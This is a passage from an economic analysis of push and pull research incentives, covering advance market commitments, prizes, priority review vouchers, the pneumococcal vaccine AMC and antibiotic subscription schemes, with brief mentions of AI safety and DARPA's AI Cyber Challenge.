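A funder therefore gains by making its promise hard to break. For the pneumococcal AMC, the World Bank held the donors' money in trust. The Center for Global Development now proposes a permanent "AMC bank" to hold funds, standardise contracts and arrange independent checks.

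Precise wording matters as much as setting the money aside. Clancy and colleagues contrast a promise to reward work on "pandemic preparedness" with one to reward a vaccine that is at least 75 percent effective against two genera of coronavirus. With the vague promise, the funder could claim the firm had fallen short, and a court would struggle to decide who was right.

Governments find long-term funding commitments difficult. American agencies generally cannot pay out money after the period for which Congress provided it, so an AMC may need an outside organisation to hold the funds. A programme that pays only for success may also have little to show for years, which makes it hard to defend even if it is working.

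A binding promise may oblige the funder to pay for something it no longer needs. Clancy and colleagues note that an innovation may arrive decades after the contract, in very different conditions.

### When pull has the advantage

Pull incentives suit funders that know what result they want but not which team or approach is best, provided they can check the result. A prize gives firms a reason to act on what they know about their own chances of success.

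Suppose two firms would each have to spend $20 million on a product with no sales. One has a 40 percent chance of success and the other 5 percent. A $20 million grant attracts both. With the seven-year wait from the earlier example, a prize of $100 million is enough for the stronger firm, while the weaker one would need $800 million.

Pull incentives also give firms a stronger reason to do the work properly. Ridley and colleagues cite an American aid programme for malaria vaccines in which researchers diverted grant money and faced theft charges. Fraud like this is extreme, but a firm with a grant can also put its weaker staff on the project or recruit too few patients for a trial.

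Despite these advantages, pull incentives can cost the government more than grants, because firms have to raise the money themselves and wait to be repaid. In the worked example, a $15 million grant would be enough to make the firm invest. The alternative, a $120 million reward with a 25 percent chance of being claimed, would cost the government about $24 million on average in today's money, assuming it borrows at 3 percent and the firm would work equally hard either way. Firms that cannot raise capital won't take part, even if they have the best ideas. Milestone payments, which reward each completed stage, can help them.

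Sayed and Snyder find that the cheapest scheme almost always includes some pull, because pull selects firms that are likely to succeed. But if a funder can use only one tool, grants are cheaper when it needs a high chance of success or when few firms could do the work. In those cases the funder has to attract weaker firms too, and they would need enormous prizes. The model assumes that the funder can specify the product exactly and that firms have enough cash, the conditions most favourable to pull.

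### Why some diseases suit an AMC

Chris Snyder, who helped design the pneumococcal AMC, told Statecraft that cancer and Alzheimer's disease are poor targets for an AMC. Treatments are badly needed, but they already have an enormous market, and sales of a successful Alzheimer's drug would cover the cost of developing it. Governments also spend heavily on research into both diseases. In the investment condition, *S* is already large, so a reward would add little.

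Malaria looked much better, since most of its victims live in countries that cannot pay high prices. It was the main case economists had in mind when they developed the idea of an AMC. Snyder explained that donors passed it over for the first attempt because the science was hard. Even if ten times as much investment raised the chance of a vaccine from 10 to 20 percent, there would still be no vaccine 80 percent of the time. Donors instead chose pneumococcal disease, for which improved vaccines were already in late trials.

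Testing the idea on a nearly finished vaccine was sensible, but it made the test easier. A reward offered that late can do little to affect whether anyone invents the vaccine. It mainly affects how many doses firms make and how soon poor countries get them. Kremer and colleagues think rewards for products further from completion might bring larger benefits, though politicians have less reason to back a project that may produce results only after they leave office.

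Ridley and colleagues tried to find the best kind of funding for each disease. In their model, the best option is a pull reward of about $2 billion plus a smaller grant for malaria, and grants alone for hepatitis B. Late-stage work on HIV needs no support. For tuberculosis, they suggest repaying part of a firm's trial costs if its drug fails, as long as the trials cost less than $1 billion. A successful tuberculosis drug would earn enough from sales to make firms prefer success, so the funder would pay only when there were no sales. These results depend on the funder knowing what trials cost, which is more realistic for familiar diseases than for a new technology.

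### When push has the advantage

Push funding suits early science, where nobody can yet describe the product that would solve the problem. Clancy and colleagues cite a 2007 US law that required fuel suppliers to use rising amounts of biofuel. Corn ethanol producers already had a working process, and they met the targets through 2022. Ethanol made from the fibrous parts of plants still needed scientific advances, and producers fell so far short that regulators repeatedly cut the targets. Guaranteed demand helped firms expand a working technology, but it wasn't enough to bring about the advances that fibrous-plant ethanol needed.

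Push funding is also better suited to research with large knowledge spillovers, because a rival may use one team's discovery to finish the product first and take the prize. A team that expects this has little reason to do the early work, or at least to publish it. Grants pay for the discovery itself. A funder can combine the two by offering grants for early research and a prize or AMC for turning the results into a product.

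Several of the economists behind this theory promote pull incentives, including Snyder, who co-wrote the framework by Clancy and colleagues. Yet the framework uses AI safety as its example of a problem that pull may not suit. A government may know that AI systems are risky without being able to say what a safe one would look like or how to test for it. Under the framework, that rules out AMCs and prizes for hitting a fixed target. A funder that knows which teams are capable can still use research contracts or a managed research programme, and one that doesn't can run a contest for the best entry.

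## Results of pull schemes outside antibiotics

In theory, firms do more research when success pays better. To test this, economists have to estimate what firms would have done without the higher reward. The best evidence comes from medicine, where population changes and government policies have raised the revenue from some products and not others. Governments rarely intended these changes as pull incentives, but economists can use them to test the same idea.

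### Revenue and new drugs

Economists use the market-size elasticity to measure the percentage change in innovation that follows a 1 percent change in expected revenue. If expected revenue from heart drugs rises by 10 percent and companies then launch 5 percent more of them, the elasticity is 0.5.

In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) found that a 1 percent larger potential market brought about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs. They didn't simply compare large markets with small ones, because a good drug creates a market as well as responding to one. Instead, they used the ageing of the American population between 1970 and 2000. As the baby boomers grew older, the market for drugs that young people take shrank and the market for those that middle-aged people take grew. A new heart drug has little effect on how many people turn 50, so if more heart drugs appeared as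 their market grew, the growth was probably the cause.

Acemoglu and Linn's elasticity of 4 measures how innovation responds to the size of the potential market, not to revenue. They calculated the potential market from the number and incomes of people in each age group, assuming that each group's habits stayed the same. When they checked against other data, actual sales rose by about 4 percent for every 1 percent rise in the potential market. Innovation therefore grew roughly in proportion to actual revenue, an elasticity of about 1, so pull incentives are less powerful than an elasticity of 4 would suggest.

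Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much weaker response. They used worldwide sales and isolated the changes that population, deaths from disease and national income could explain. Their average elasticity was 0.23. They also worked out what this implies for the price of one more drug:

additional revenue needed = average revenue per drug / elasticity.

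Their results imply that an average drug earns about $575 million over its life, in present value. One more drug therefore requires $575 million / 0.23 = $2.5 billion of additional revenue, or about $203 million a year for 20 years. The $2.5 billion figure is plausible because developing a drug cost $800 million to $1 billion by the estimates they used. Production and marketing take about half of revenue, so a company would need $1.6 billion to $2 billion to break even.

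The same formula is a useful check on higher estimates. With an elasticity of 4, one more drug would take only $144 million of revenue, less than a fifth of what it costs to develop. But the low estimate isn't precise either. Dubois and colleagues got elasticities from 0.03 to 0.32 with different statistical models, so one more drug could take anywhere from $1.8 billion to $19 billion of revenue.

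In *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues (2025) reviewed these studies alongside several others, including a simulation by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and work by Blume-Kohout and Sood on Medicare Part D, the drug subsidy for older Americans that Congress passed in 2003.

| Study | Source of the change in revenue | Measure of innovation | Elasticity |
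|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn | Ageing of the American population | New drugs | 4 to 6 for the potential market, 1 to 1.5 for actual revenue |
| Blume-Kohout and Sood | Medicare drug subsidy | First trials in people | 2.4 to 4.7 |
| Blume-Kohout and Sood | Medicare drug subsidy | Drug launches | 2.8 |
| Dubois and colleagues | Population, deaths and income worldwide | New active ingredients | 0.23 |
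| CBO simulation | Lower profits on the most profitable drugs | New drugs | At least 0.45 |

Filson and colleagues conclude that the long-run elasticity of innovation with respect to American revenue is typically between 0.25 and 1.5, meaning that 10 percent more revenue would bring 2.5 to 15 percent more innovation. Every credible study they found estimated an elasticity above zero. But if a funder planned for an elasticity of 1.5 and the true figure was 0.25, the money would bring only a sixth of the additional innovation expected.

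### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement is about timing. After Congress passed the Medicare subsidy, the number of drugs starting trials was 26 percent above its previous trend in 2004 and 2005, and 51 percent above it from 2008 to 2010. The increase may not last, because companies that see many rivals entering a market expect lower profits there and start fewer projects. Filson and colleagues describe a simulation in which every country abolishes price controls and the number of research programmes almost triples at first, then settles at about 50 percent above its old level. An economist who measured the response early would get an elasticity four times the long-run value.

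Studies also measure innovation in different ways. Cookson (2024) lists elasticities from 0.45 to 5 alongside each study's measure, and notes that researchers don't agree on what innovation means. Companies can start trials fairly quickly when a market grows, but if the added trials test weaker drug candidates, more of them will fail. For example, trials could rise by 30 percent while useful new drugs rise by 10 percent.

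Where the revenue comes from also matters, because drugs are more profitable in the United States than elsewhere. The United States accounted for about 40 percent of the revenue that Dubois and colleagues studied. If companies responded only to US revenue, the elasticity for that revenue would be 0.58 instead of 0.23.

Some estimates come from simulated price cuts. A cut can eliminate a drug's profit and stop the research, but a price rise of the same size has a smaller effect. One simulation gives an elasticity of about 0.6 for price cuts of 10 to 25 percent and 1.4 for cuts of 40 to 50 percent. Pull incentives add revenue, so the figures for deep cuts are a poor guide to their likely effect.

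An elasticity can be meaningless when a market starts at or near zero, because growth from zero is an infinite percentage increase. Cookson gives an elasticity of 2.75 for a study of American vaccine policy, but one of the policies raised hepatitis B vaccination of infants from almost nothing to 90 percent in a decade. Filson and colleagues tried a formula that avoids this problem and got 0.44 for hepatitis B and 14.33 for flu. The same problem would arise for a new product with no existing market.

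### Early research or late trials

The vaccine study better shows what kind of research the firms did. In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, Finkelstein (2004) examined three American policies. One recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, another made flu vaccines free for older people on Medicare, and the third protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. All three were meant to get more people vaccinated with existing products, but they also made improved vaccines more profitable.

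Finkelstein compared the diseases affected by these policies with 26 others. Before the policies, companies started an average of about 0.5 vaccine trials a year for each affected disease. The policies added 1.2 or 1.3 a year. The increase began about a year after each policy and lasted to the end of the data, so companies were probably not just bringing forward trials they had already planned. After seven years, regulators were also approving 0.3 to 0.4 more vaccines a year for each affected disease.

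The number of trials increased substantially, but research spending rose little compared with expected revenue. For hepatitis B and flu, expected revenue rose by an average of $308 million a year. At about $16 million a trial, 1.2 more trials cost roughly $19 million, so companies spent about 6 cents more on research for each additional dollar of expected revenue.

Finkelstein found no clear increase in animal testing or patents. This fits the suspicion that pull incentives mostly lead companies to revive shelved candidates, but the evidence is fairly weak. The estimated increase in company patents was about 0.2 a year per disease, which is large compared with an average of under 0.3 but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The data on animal testing were also less reliable than those on human trials.

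Other evidence suggests that early research does respond. One study on Cookson's list found an elasticity of 2.2 for early patent applications. Acemoglu and Linn found that drugs with new active ingredients responded most to the market at launch and five years later. Since a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, companies seem to have planned for market changes 10 to 20 years ahead.

Filson and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the same. Once a company has discovered a promising molecule, the money spent finding it is gone whether or not the company runs a trial, so a trial is often worth running even if the market shrinks. The decision to look for a molecule should depend more on expected revenue.

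The evidence for a late-stage response is stronger because Finkelstein could compare affected diseases with similar unaffected ones over a short period. The early-stage response may also depend on how reliable the future revenue looks. A company has more reason to be confident that today's 50-year-olds will be 65 in 15 years than that a government will keep a promise for that long.

Finkelstein judged the additional vaccine research wasteful for most of the diseases affected, though on a small scale, because the new products would mainly take sales from existing ones. In one case, however, better vaccines brought more benefit than vaccinating more people with the old one.

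### Rare diseases

The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 is mostly a test of push funding. Its main incentive was a tax credit worth half the cost of clinical trials for diseases affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. Companies could claim the credit whether or not the drug worked. The Act also gave approved drugs seven years of exclusivity, which is a pull incentive, but Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization*, considered this of little value to drugs that already had a patent, as most did.

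Yin compared rare diseases with uncommon ones that affected too many people to qualify for the Orphan Drug Act's incentives. The Act increased the number of new trials for long-recognised rare diseases by 68 percent a year on average. For the rarest diseases, the increase lasted only a few years, probably because companies finished drugs they had previously shelved and then had nothing more worth developing.

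In *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, Yin (2008) explains that a tax credit lowers a company's costs but doesn't give it more customers. Suppose a project costs $20 million and its expected sales are worth $5 million. Even if the government pays half the cost, the company loses $5 million. This is a reason to use pull incentives for very small markets, though it isn't evidence that they work there.

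Companies also exploited the 200,000 limit. A company with a drug for a disease affecting 250,000 people could apply for approval to treat a subgroup of 150,000 and claim the credit. Doctors could then prescribe the drug to everyone with the disease. Yin estimates that about a quarter of the trials attributed to the Act were for diseases that companies had divided in this way. At least 10 percent were relabelled trials that companies would have run anyway. Counting all these trials as new research would exaggerate the Act's effect.

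### Priority review vouchers

Priority review vouchers are a purer test of pull incentives, since a company receives one only if its drug wins approval. American regulators award them for drugs against tropical diseases, rare childhood diseases and certain security threats such as anthrax. The holder can sell the voucher or use it to get a faster review of another drug.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 31 vouchers awarded between 2009 and 2019. Companies sold 17 of them for about $67 million to $350 million each. The few available studies found that the vouchers had little or no effect on drug development, but all seven drug companies GAO interviewed said vouchers had been a factor in their decisions.

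Companies that might receive vouchers have a reason to say that they work. Studies are more objective, but the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found only one for each of the three programmes, according to FDA Law Blog's *The Value of Priority Review Vouchers*. For childhood diseases, Pink Sheet's *Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Not Generating New Drug Trials* reports no significant difference in the number of drugs entering trials before and after the programme began. RAPS reported that officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which runs the programme, told GAO they had seen no evidence it was effective.

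The elasticity studies would predict a small effect. Suppose each of the 31 vouchers was worth $200 million, for a total of $6.2 billion. Dubois and colleagues estimate that one more drug takes $2.5 billion of revenue, or about $1.25 billion after production and marketing costs. The vouchers would then have produced about five additional drugs in a decade, across three programmes. A simple before-and-after study could easily miss an effect that small. The vouchers may have worked about as well as their price would suggest, with most of the money rewarding companies for drugs they would have developed anyway.

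Poor eligibility rules probably made this worse. A company could earn a voucher by bringing an old foreign drug to America, which is useful work but doesn't involve inventing anything. Researchers and other groups told GAO that vouchers should go only to drugs new to the world market, according to RAPS (2020).

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-known pull scheme is the first AMC, for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. When donors made their pledge in 2007, the disease was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway and Russia promised $1.45 billion between them, and the Gates Foundation added $50 million.

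Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, launched the scheme in 2009. Manufacturers could sign ten-year contracts to supply vaccines for no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, they received a top-up on their first doses, which brought the price to about $7. In the first round, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the expected need, so each secured 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. With a top-up of about $3.50 a dose, that would cover about 64 million doses, or just over two years of each company's supply.

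The scheme was open to 73 countries. To join, a country had to make a small payment towards the vaccines and already be giving 70 percent of its children the standard vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. By 2016, 60 of the 73 were using the pneumococcal vaccine. By 2018, it was reaching nearly half of the children in Gavi's countries, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Coverage would have been higher if India had joined sooner, but it began only in 2017, in a few states.

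By 2020, the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Gavi also spent $3.3 billion of its own money on them, so the total cost was about $5 billion, or roughly $7,000 for each life saved. That is a very good result for the vaccines, but it is only weak evidence that the AMC worked, because many of the children would probably have been vaccinated without it.

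Snyder told Statecraft that the advance market commitment can't be credited with creating the vaccines, which were already in late-stage trials. Pfizer's earlier version sold for $180 a course in rich countries, so companies had a good reason to finish the improved ones anyway. The commitment may have persuaded them to build more capacity and supply poor countries sooner.

To estimate this effect, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine for rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi spent a similar amount on rotavirus vaccines in the same period, but without an AMC. In poor countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine. If it had spread only as fast as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it, and more than 12 million years of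 healthy life would have been lost.

By this comparison, the AMC was responsible for somewhat less than half of the children vaccinated. If lives saved are proportional to vaccinations, it saved about 300,000 of the 700,000 lives. Even this estimate assumes that the AMC caused the whole difference between the two vaccines, which is a lot to conclude from a single pair. For example, Kremer and colleagues take the worse shortages of rotavirus vaccine as a sign that the AMC encouraged manufacturers to build capacity, but rotavirus manufacturers may have had more trouble making their product.

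Rotavirus was a reasonable choice. Of the other five vaccines Gavi was introducing at the time, three were old products, the fourth (yellow fever) was little used in rich countries, and the fifth (HPV) is for older children, who are harder to reach. The estimate of healthy years saved may still be too high, because it uses an old figure for the harm from pneumococcal disease, which had been falling in poor countries for two decades.

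Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the AMC, admit that they "lack a valid counterfactual". They argue that the vaccine was such good value that even a small chance of speeding up its rollout would have made the scheme worthwhile. Dividing the $1.5 billion fund by the 12 million healthy years estimated from the comparison with rotavirus gives $125 per healthy year. If the AMC caused only a tenth of that difference, each healthy year would have cost $1,250. The World Health Organization's limit for calling a treatment highly cost-effective is a year's income per person, which is less than $1,250 in some of the poorest countries.

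Their argument is a good case for buying the vaccine but a weaker case for buying it through an AMC, because the donors could have spent the same $1.5 billion on ordinary purchases. The rotavirus comparison is the only evidence that ordinary purchases would have worked less well.

The donors may also have paid more than they needed. GSK and Pfizer kept supplying the vaccine after the price fell to $2.90, which suggests that at least one of them would have accepted less from the start. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019 and reportedly planned to charge $2. It had also received a lot of push funding, so its entry isn't a clear success for pull funding.

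### Carbon removal

Few funders have copied the pneumococcal AMC. The largest successor is Frontier, a group of companies, led by the payments firm Stripe, that have promised to buy permanent carbon removal. The group has now committed $1.8 billion, according to the Center for Global Development.

In its first large contract, in 2023, Frontier agreed to pay Charm Industrial $53 million to remove 112,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2030, or about $470 a tonne. Charm turns plant waste into an oil and pumps it underground. By 2025, suppliers across the industry had delivered only a small share of the tonnes they had sold, so it is too early to judge whether large contracts lead to removal on a similar scale.

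Frontier's purchases are more likely to be additional than the pneumococcal AMC's, because nobody gets a private benefit from a tonne of carbon stored underground and there is no rich-country market to attract suppliers. But Microsoft had bought far more carbon removal than Frontier by 2025, so some of Frontier's suppliers might have found other customers. A lower price per tonne in 2030 would also be weak evidence that Frontier had reduced costs, since costs often fall as engineers gain experience, whoever the buyer is.

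### Technology prizes

Prizes are harder to evaluate than vaccine purchases because there is often nothing similar to compare them with. People are also less likely to remember prizes that nobody won.

The $10 million Ansari XPRIZE for private spaceflight went to SpaceShipOne in 2004. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had spent more than $20 million on the spacecraft. Supporters of prizes like that competitors spend more than the funder does. But a team that spends $20 million to win $10 million must have other motives, and might have built the spacecraft without the prize. The winning design was also far from a product. Virgin Galactic, which licensed the technology, didn't start commercial flights until 2023.

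DARPA had a quicker success with driverless vehicles. In its first Grand Challenge, in 2004, no vehicle got further than about seven miles along a desert course of more than 140. In 2005, with the prize doubled to $2 million, five vehicles finished a course of 132 miles. Progress that fast is some evidence that the contest mattered, although universities had been working on driverless vehicles for years with government grants. The contest also brought together people who later built the industry, including the leader of Stanford's winning team, who started Google's self-driving car project.

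Netflix offered $1 million in 2006 to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own system. A team won in 2009, but accuracy was only part of what Netflix needed, and it never used the full winning program. It said the gain in accuracy didn't justify the engineering work, and by then it was moving from posting DVDs to streaming, where it had other ways to learn what people liked. It did use two methods from an earlier stage of the contest.

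Some prizes fail because the target is too hard. Google offered $20 million to the first private team to land a vehicle on the Moon, drive it 500 metres and send back video. After several extensions, the Google Lunar XPRIZE ended in 2018 without a winner. SpaceIL, one of the teams, launched a lander the following year, but it crashed. Because a pull incentive pays for success, Google kept most of its money, while the teams bore the cost of years of work.

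A prize can also partly fail. The $10 million Qualcomm Tricorder XPRIZE was for a portable device that could diagnose more than a dozen conditions without a doctor. When the contest ended in 2017, no team had met all the accuracy requirements, so XPRIZE gave the two best teams smaller awards instead of the full first prize. In such cases, organisers must either deny the full prize to teams that have already spent their own money or have the sponsor pay for something that doesn't meet its requirements.

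Economists can learn more from a long series of prizes than from individual contests. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) studies the farm machinery competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. For part of that time, the society chose the type of machine by a fixed rotation, so it couldn't favour technologies that were already about to improve. This helps show whether the prizes caused the innovation. The prizes attracted many more entries and improved the quality of patents in the chosen categories. The increase didn't seem to come from inventors switching from other work.

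They also found that medals mattered more than prize money. Farmers used gold medals to choose which machine to buy, so the winners' main reward was probably higher sales. That is encouraging for a funder with a small budget, but only if customers want the product once they know it is good.

### A prize for AI

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, shows that pull incentives can target AI. Teams built systems to find and repair security flaws in software without human help. DARPA planted flaws in real programs, which let it score the systems automatically.

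In the 2024 semifinal, the teams found 37 percent of the planted flaws and repaired 25 percent. In the final a year later, they found 54 of 63 (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The winner, Team Atlanta, received $4 million.

It is hard to say how much of this progress was due to the prize. The language models the teams used improved a great deal that year, and would have done so anyway. DARPA also used push funding, giving seven small companies $1 million each to take part. The prize probably got skilled teams to apply general-purpose models to a public problem sooner. It didn't need to create the models, much as the pneumococcal AMC didn't need to create the vaccine.

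The winning systems were AI agents, because they had to search a program, test it and change it on their own. DARPA could tell whether a repair worked by running the repaired program.

### What the successes share

In most of the successful cases, someone already had a partly working solution. Vaccine makers had candidates in late trials, and university laboratories had vehicles that could drive some distance by themselves. Landing on the Moon was much further from what private teams could do. Pull incentives may work better for distant goals than this pattern suggests, because funders have mostly avoided using them for such goals. Nobody has tried a large AMC for malaria, for example, so the lack of a success there isn't evidence against the idea.

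A pull scheme is more likely to succeed when the product it rewards is nearly finished, but it is then less clear that the scheme made a difference, since the product may well have arrived anyway. The strongest evidence of an effect therefore tends to concern speed and quantity, such as vaccines reaching poor countries five years sooner.

The successful schemes also paid for something the funder could count and wanted for its own sake, such as vaccinated children. Better predictions of film ratings were only a stand-in for happier customers, and a voucher for an old drug rewarded getting it approved rather than inventing a new one.

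Companies seldom took part for the reward alone. Vaccine makers also had customers in rich countries, and prize winners gained publicity and future business. If the reward were the only incentive, it would probably have to be much larger, closer to the $2.5 billion that Dubois and colleagues estimate is needed for one more drug.

The fourth premise, that pull incentives increase the research they target, is therefore true in general, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. There is good evidence that they lead to more trials, more factories and improvements to working technology. The evidence is mixed for early research, and there is hardly any for inventing a new kind of product with no other market.

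## Results of pull schemes for antibiotics

Governments have tried to improve the rewards for new antibiotics since at least 2012. Better rewards could keep existing drugs on sale, save the companies that make them from bankruptcy, or lead companies to start research they would not otherwise have started. Only the last of these resembles what a reward for non-agentic AI would have to achieve. So far there is some evidence that payments keep drugs available, very little that they save companies, and none that they have led to new research.

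### The English pilot

In July 2022, the National Health Service (NHS) in England began paying a fixed yearly fee for two antibiotics, Pfizer's ceftazidime–avibactam and Shionogi's cefiderocol, regardless of how much doctors prescribed. NICE, the agency that judges whether treatments are good value for the NHS, had first assessed each drug's value to the health service. NICE's *A new model for evaluating and purchasing antimicrobials in the UK* describes these contracts as a global first.

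Each company received £10 million a year, the most the pilot allowed. *Why is the UK subscription model for antibiotics considered successful?* (Glover, Singer and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a ten-year guarantee worth £200 million, with a break clause after three years. The official notice for the Pfizer contract, NHS England's *Provision of an Existing Antimicrobial to the NHS in England* (2022), gives a three-year term that the NHS could extend by up to seven years. The two companies could therefore count on only £60 million between them.

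The contracts can't have caused anyone to invent either drug, because both were already on the market. American regulators had approved Shionogi's drug in 2019, although the NHS advertised the company's contract as one for a "new" antimicrobial. At most, the pilot could show developers that a government was willing to sign such a contract and pay, which might make later promises more believable.

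### The points system

For the permanent scheme, announced in 2024, the NHS replaced the detailed valuation of each drug with a points system. Under the rules in NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model*, a drug must work against bacteria on the World Health Organization's priority list. The company must guarantee supply, meet environmental standards in manufacturing, show that its finances are sound and stop tying its sales staff's pay to antibiotic sales. Regulators must have approved the drug since the previous round or be likely to do so soon, although the first round also admitted drugs that met the pilot's criteria.

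A panel then scores the drug on 17 criteria covering its effectiveness and the need for it, its pharmacological benefits, and its benefits to the health system. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Everything you need to know about the NHS antibiotic subscription model*, activity against the priority bacteria makes up 12.2 percent of the total score, while stability in storage makes up 2.7 percent. Raising a drug's mark from 50 to 100 would add 6.1 points to its total for activity against the bacteria, but about 1.4 points for storage.

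| Total score out of 100 | NHS label | Yearly payment from England |
|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | Breakthrough | £20 million |
| 70 to 79 | Critical | £15 million |
| 60 to 69 | Priority | £10 million |
| 50 to 59 | Important | £5 million |
| Below 50 | None | No contract |

A drug that scores 80 instead of 79 earns £5 million more a year, or £75 million over the longest possible contract of 15 years. Many respondents to the NHS's consultation thought very few drugs would reach the higher payments, according to NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model: thematic analysis report*. Some also said the panel wanted trial evidence on resistant infections, which companies could not realistically collect because too few patients have these infections.

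Hospitals still pay an invoice price for the drugs they use. The NHS aims to set this price low enough that hospitals don't avoid a drug their patients need, but high enough that they don't use it carelessly. A subscription alone wouldn't stop a hospital from choosing a cheaper, less suitable drug to protect its own budget.

The scheme has £100 million a year for contracts from the first round, enough for five drugs at the highest rate or 20 at the lowest, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m*. Over 16 years it comes to £1.6 billion. PIRU's *Evaluability assessment of the antimicrobial resistance (AMR) subscription model* describes this as money the government has committed, but The Pharmaceutical Journal calls it a forecast of the most the NHS might spend, which seems more accurate. Contracts initially last only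 three years, and the NHS can cut a drug's payment or end its contract if the drug becomes less valuable. This protects taxpayers from paying for a disappointing drug, but a developer has to worry that the NHS will lower its offer once the research is done.

The scheme is also late. In August 2024, NHS England (2024) published a tender for contracts due to start on 1 April 2026. In June 2026, a health minister told Parliament that the NHS would probably award the contracts in November and that they would start in the first quarter of 2027 (Hodgson (2026), in *Antimicrobials*). A government progress report published on 4 December again gave 2027 as the start, according to Marshall (2026), in *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027*. The NHS does not appear to have announced any winners by then. The original two drugs are still the only ones known to have received an NHS subscription,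 more than four years after the pilot began.

### Calling the scheme a success

NHS England called the pilot successful in July 2023, a year after the payments began. Glover and colleagues found no published evaluation and no measures of success set in advance. They complained that official statements didn't explain how the pilot had succeeded "other than the money having been spent". They had already warned that the NHS was overpaying for existing drugs, and that the money was unlikely to reach the small companies that do most antibiotic research.

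They suspect that officials declared success early for political reasons, partly to encourage the European Union and the United States to set up schemes of their own. They are guessing about motives, but their criticism of the evidence is sound. It doesn't show that the pilot failed, since a new antibiotic takes about 12 years to develop and no scheme could have produced one in a year. The pilot did show that a health service could put a value on an antibiotic and sign a contract whose payments didn't depend on sales. That is an administrative achievement, though a much smaller one than getting companies to do more research.

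*Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a report by the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, lists the scheme among the government's successes, but says only that the NHS intended it to encourage new antibiotics.

PIRU, a university research unit, studied how to evaluate the scheme. Its researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed people in government, industry and universities, and held a workshop with the officials who run the scheme. They report that nobody has yet evaluated it independently. Its effects on innovation, resistance and health will probably take many years to appear, and will be hard to distinguish from the effects of other factors. The health effects will be even harder to measure because few patients need the drugs.

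The researchers think an early evaluation could study whether other countries adopt similar schemes and how the market responds, for instance through the number of bids, investors' interest and the number of drugs in development. These measures would be useful, but most would not show that the scheme leads to new research. A company with a finished drug will bid for the money whether or not the scheme influenced its research, and other governments may copy a popular idea that doesn't work.

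The number of drugs in development is a better measure if there is something to compare it with. An evaluator could compare drugs for bacteria on the priority list with drugs for similar bacteria not on it, as Finkelstein compared vaccines affected by American policies with those that were not. Even then, the British scheme may be too small for its effect to show up.

### Sweden, Japan and Canada

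Sweden's Public Health Agency ran a pilot with the more modest aim of keeping new antibiotics available in the country. Companies had little reason to sell them there because Sweden has few resistant infections. From 2020, the agency guaranteed companies an income of about SEK 4 million (roughly $400,000) a year for each drug. If hospitals bought SEK 1.5 million of a drug, for example, the state would add SEK 2.5 million. In return, the company had to keep a stock in Sweden and deliver it quickly.

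The agency judged that the pilot had improved access to the drugs. The companies had already developed them and only needed a reason to keep them in stock, so $400,000 a year could be enough. The pilot was not meant to pay for research, and that sum could hardly have done so.

In 2023, Japan began a pilot revenue guarantee for cefiderocol, an existing drug that the English and Swedish pilots had also covered. Canada's pilot is likewise meant to improve access to existing drugs that companies may not find worth selling there. In June 2026, *After the Market Failure*, from the foresight site Shaping Tomorrow, still listed the expansion of the Swedish, Japanese and Canadian pilots into permanent schemes as something to watch for.

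Supply schemes are easier to judge than research schemes because an evaluator can check within months whether a hospital can get a drug. It is also easier to tell whether the payment caused the result. If a company has gone years without launching a drug in a country, then launches it soon after the government offers to pay, the payment is a likely cause.

### The United States and the European Union

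The GAIN Act, a 2012 American law, gives qualifying antibiotics five years of exclusivity on top of the five that new drugs already receive. But patents typically last about ten years after launch, so the extension often adds little.

Regulators approved the first three qualifying antibiotics, dalbavancin, tedizolid and oritavancin, in 2014. All three were in human trials before the Act passed, so they don't count as its results. The Act may have encouraged companies to finish some drugs, but it offers no greater reward for a new kind of antibiotic than for a variation on an old one.

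Plazomicin also qualified for the additional exclusivity, but its maker, Achaogen, went bankrupt within a year of the drug's approval, too early to benefit from the added years of protection.

The PASTEUR Act would address this by having the American government pay for antibiotics by subscription. Members of Congress introduced it in 2021 and again in 2023. The government would pay between $750 million and $3 billion for each drug, over a period of up to ten years or until the patent expires, according to Hofer and Hampson's *Proposals for a Novel UK Antimicrobial Subscription Model* (2023). In June 2026, Shaping Tomorrow still listed a committee or floor vote on the bill as an event to watch for.

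The European Union has gone further in law, but its transferable exclusivity voucher has no results yet because the law creating it is only now entering into force. Under the European Commission's 2023 proposal, each voucher would add one year of data protection.

That additional year could be worth far more than a British subscription if the drug sells $1 billion a year, but an antibiotic developer that sold the voucher would receive only part of the value. One investor told Hofer and Hampson that a voucher might bring in money sooner than a subscription, but that its value was hard to predict. Most of the investors they interviewed would have preferred a European subscription.

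### How large the reward would have to be

In the best-known estimate, Outterson put the global reward for one new antibiotic at $4.2 billion over ten years if the reward replaced all income from sales. Hofer and Hampson interviewed investors, some of whom thought this was too high and others too low.

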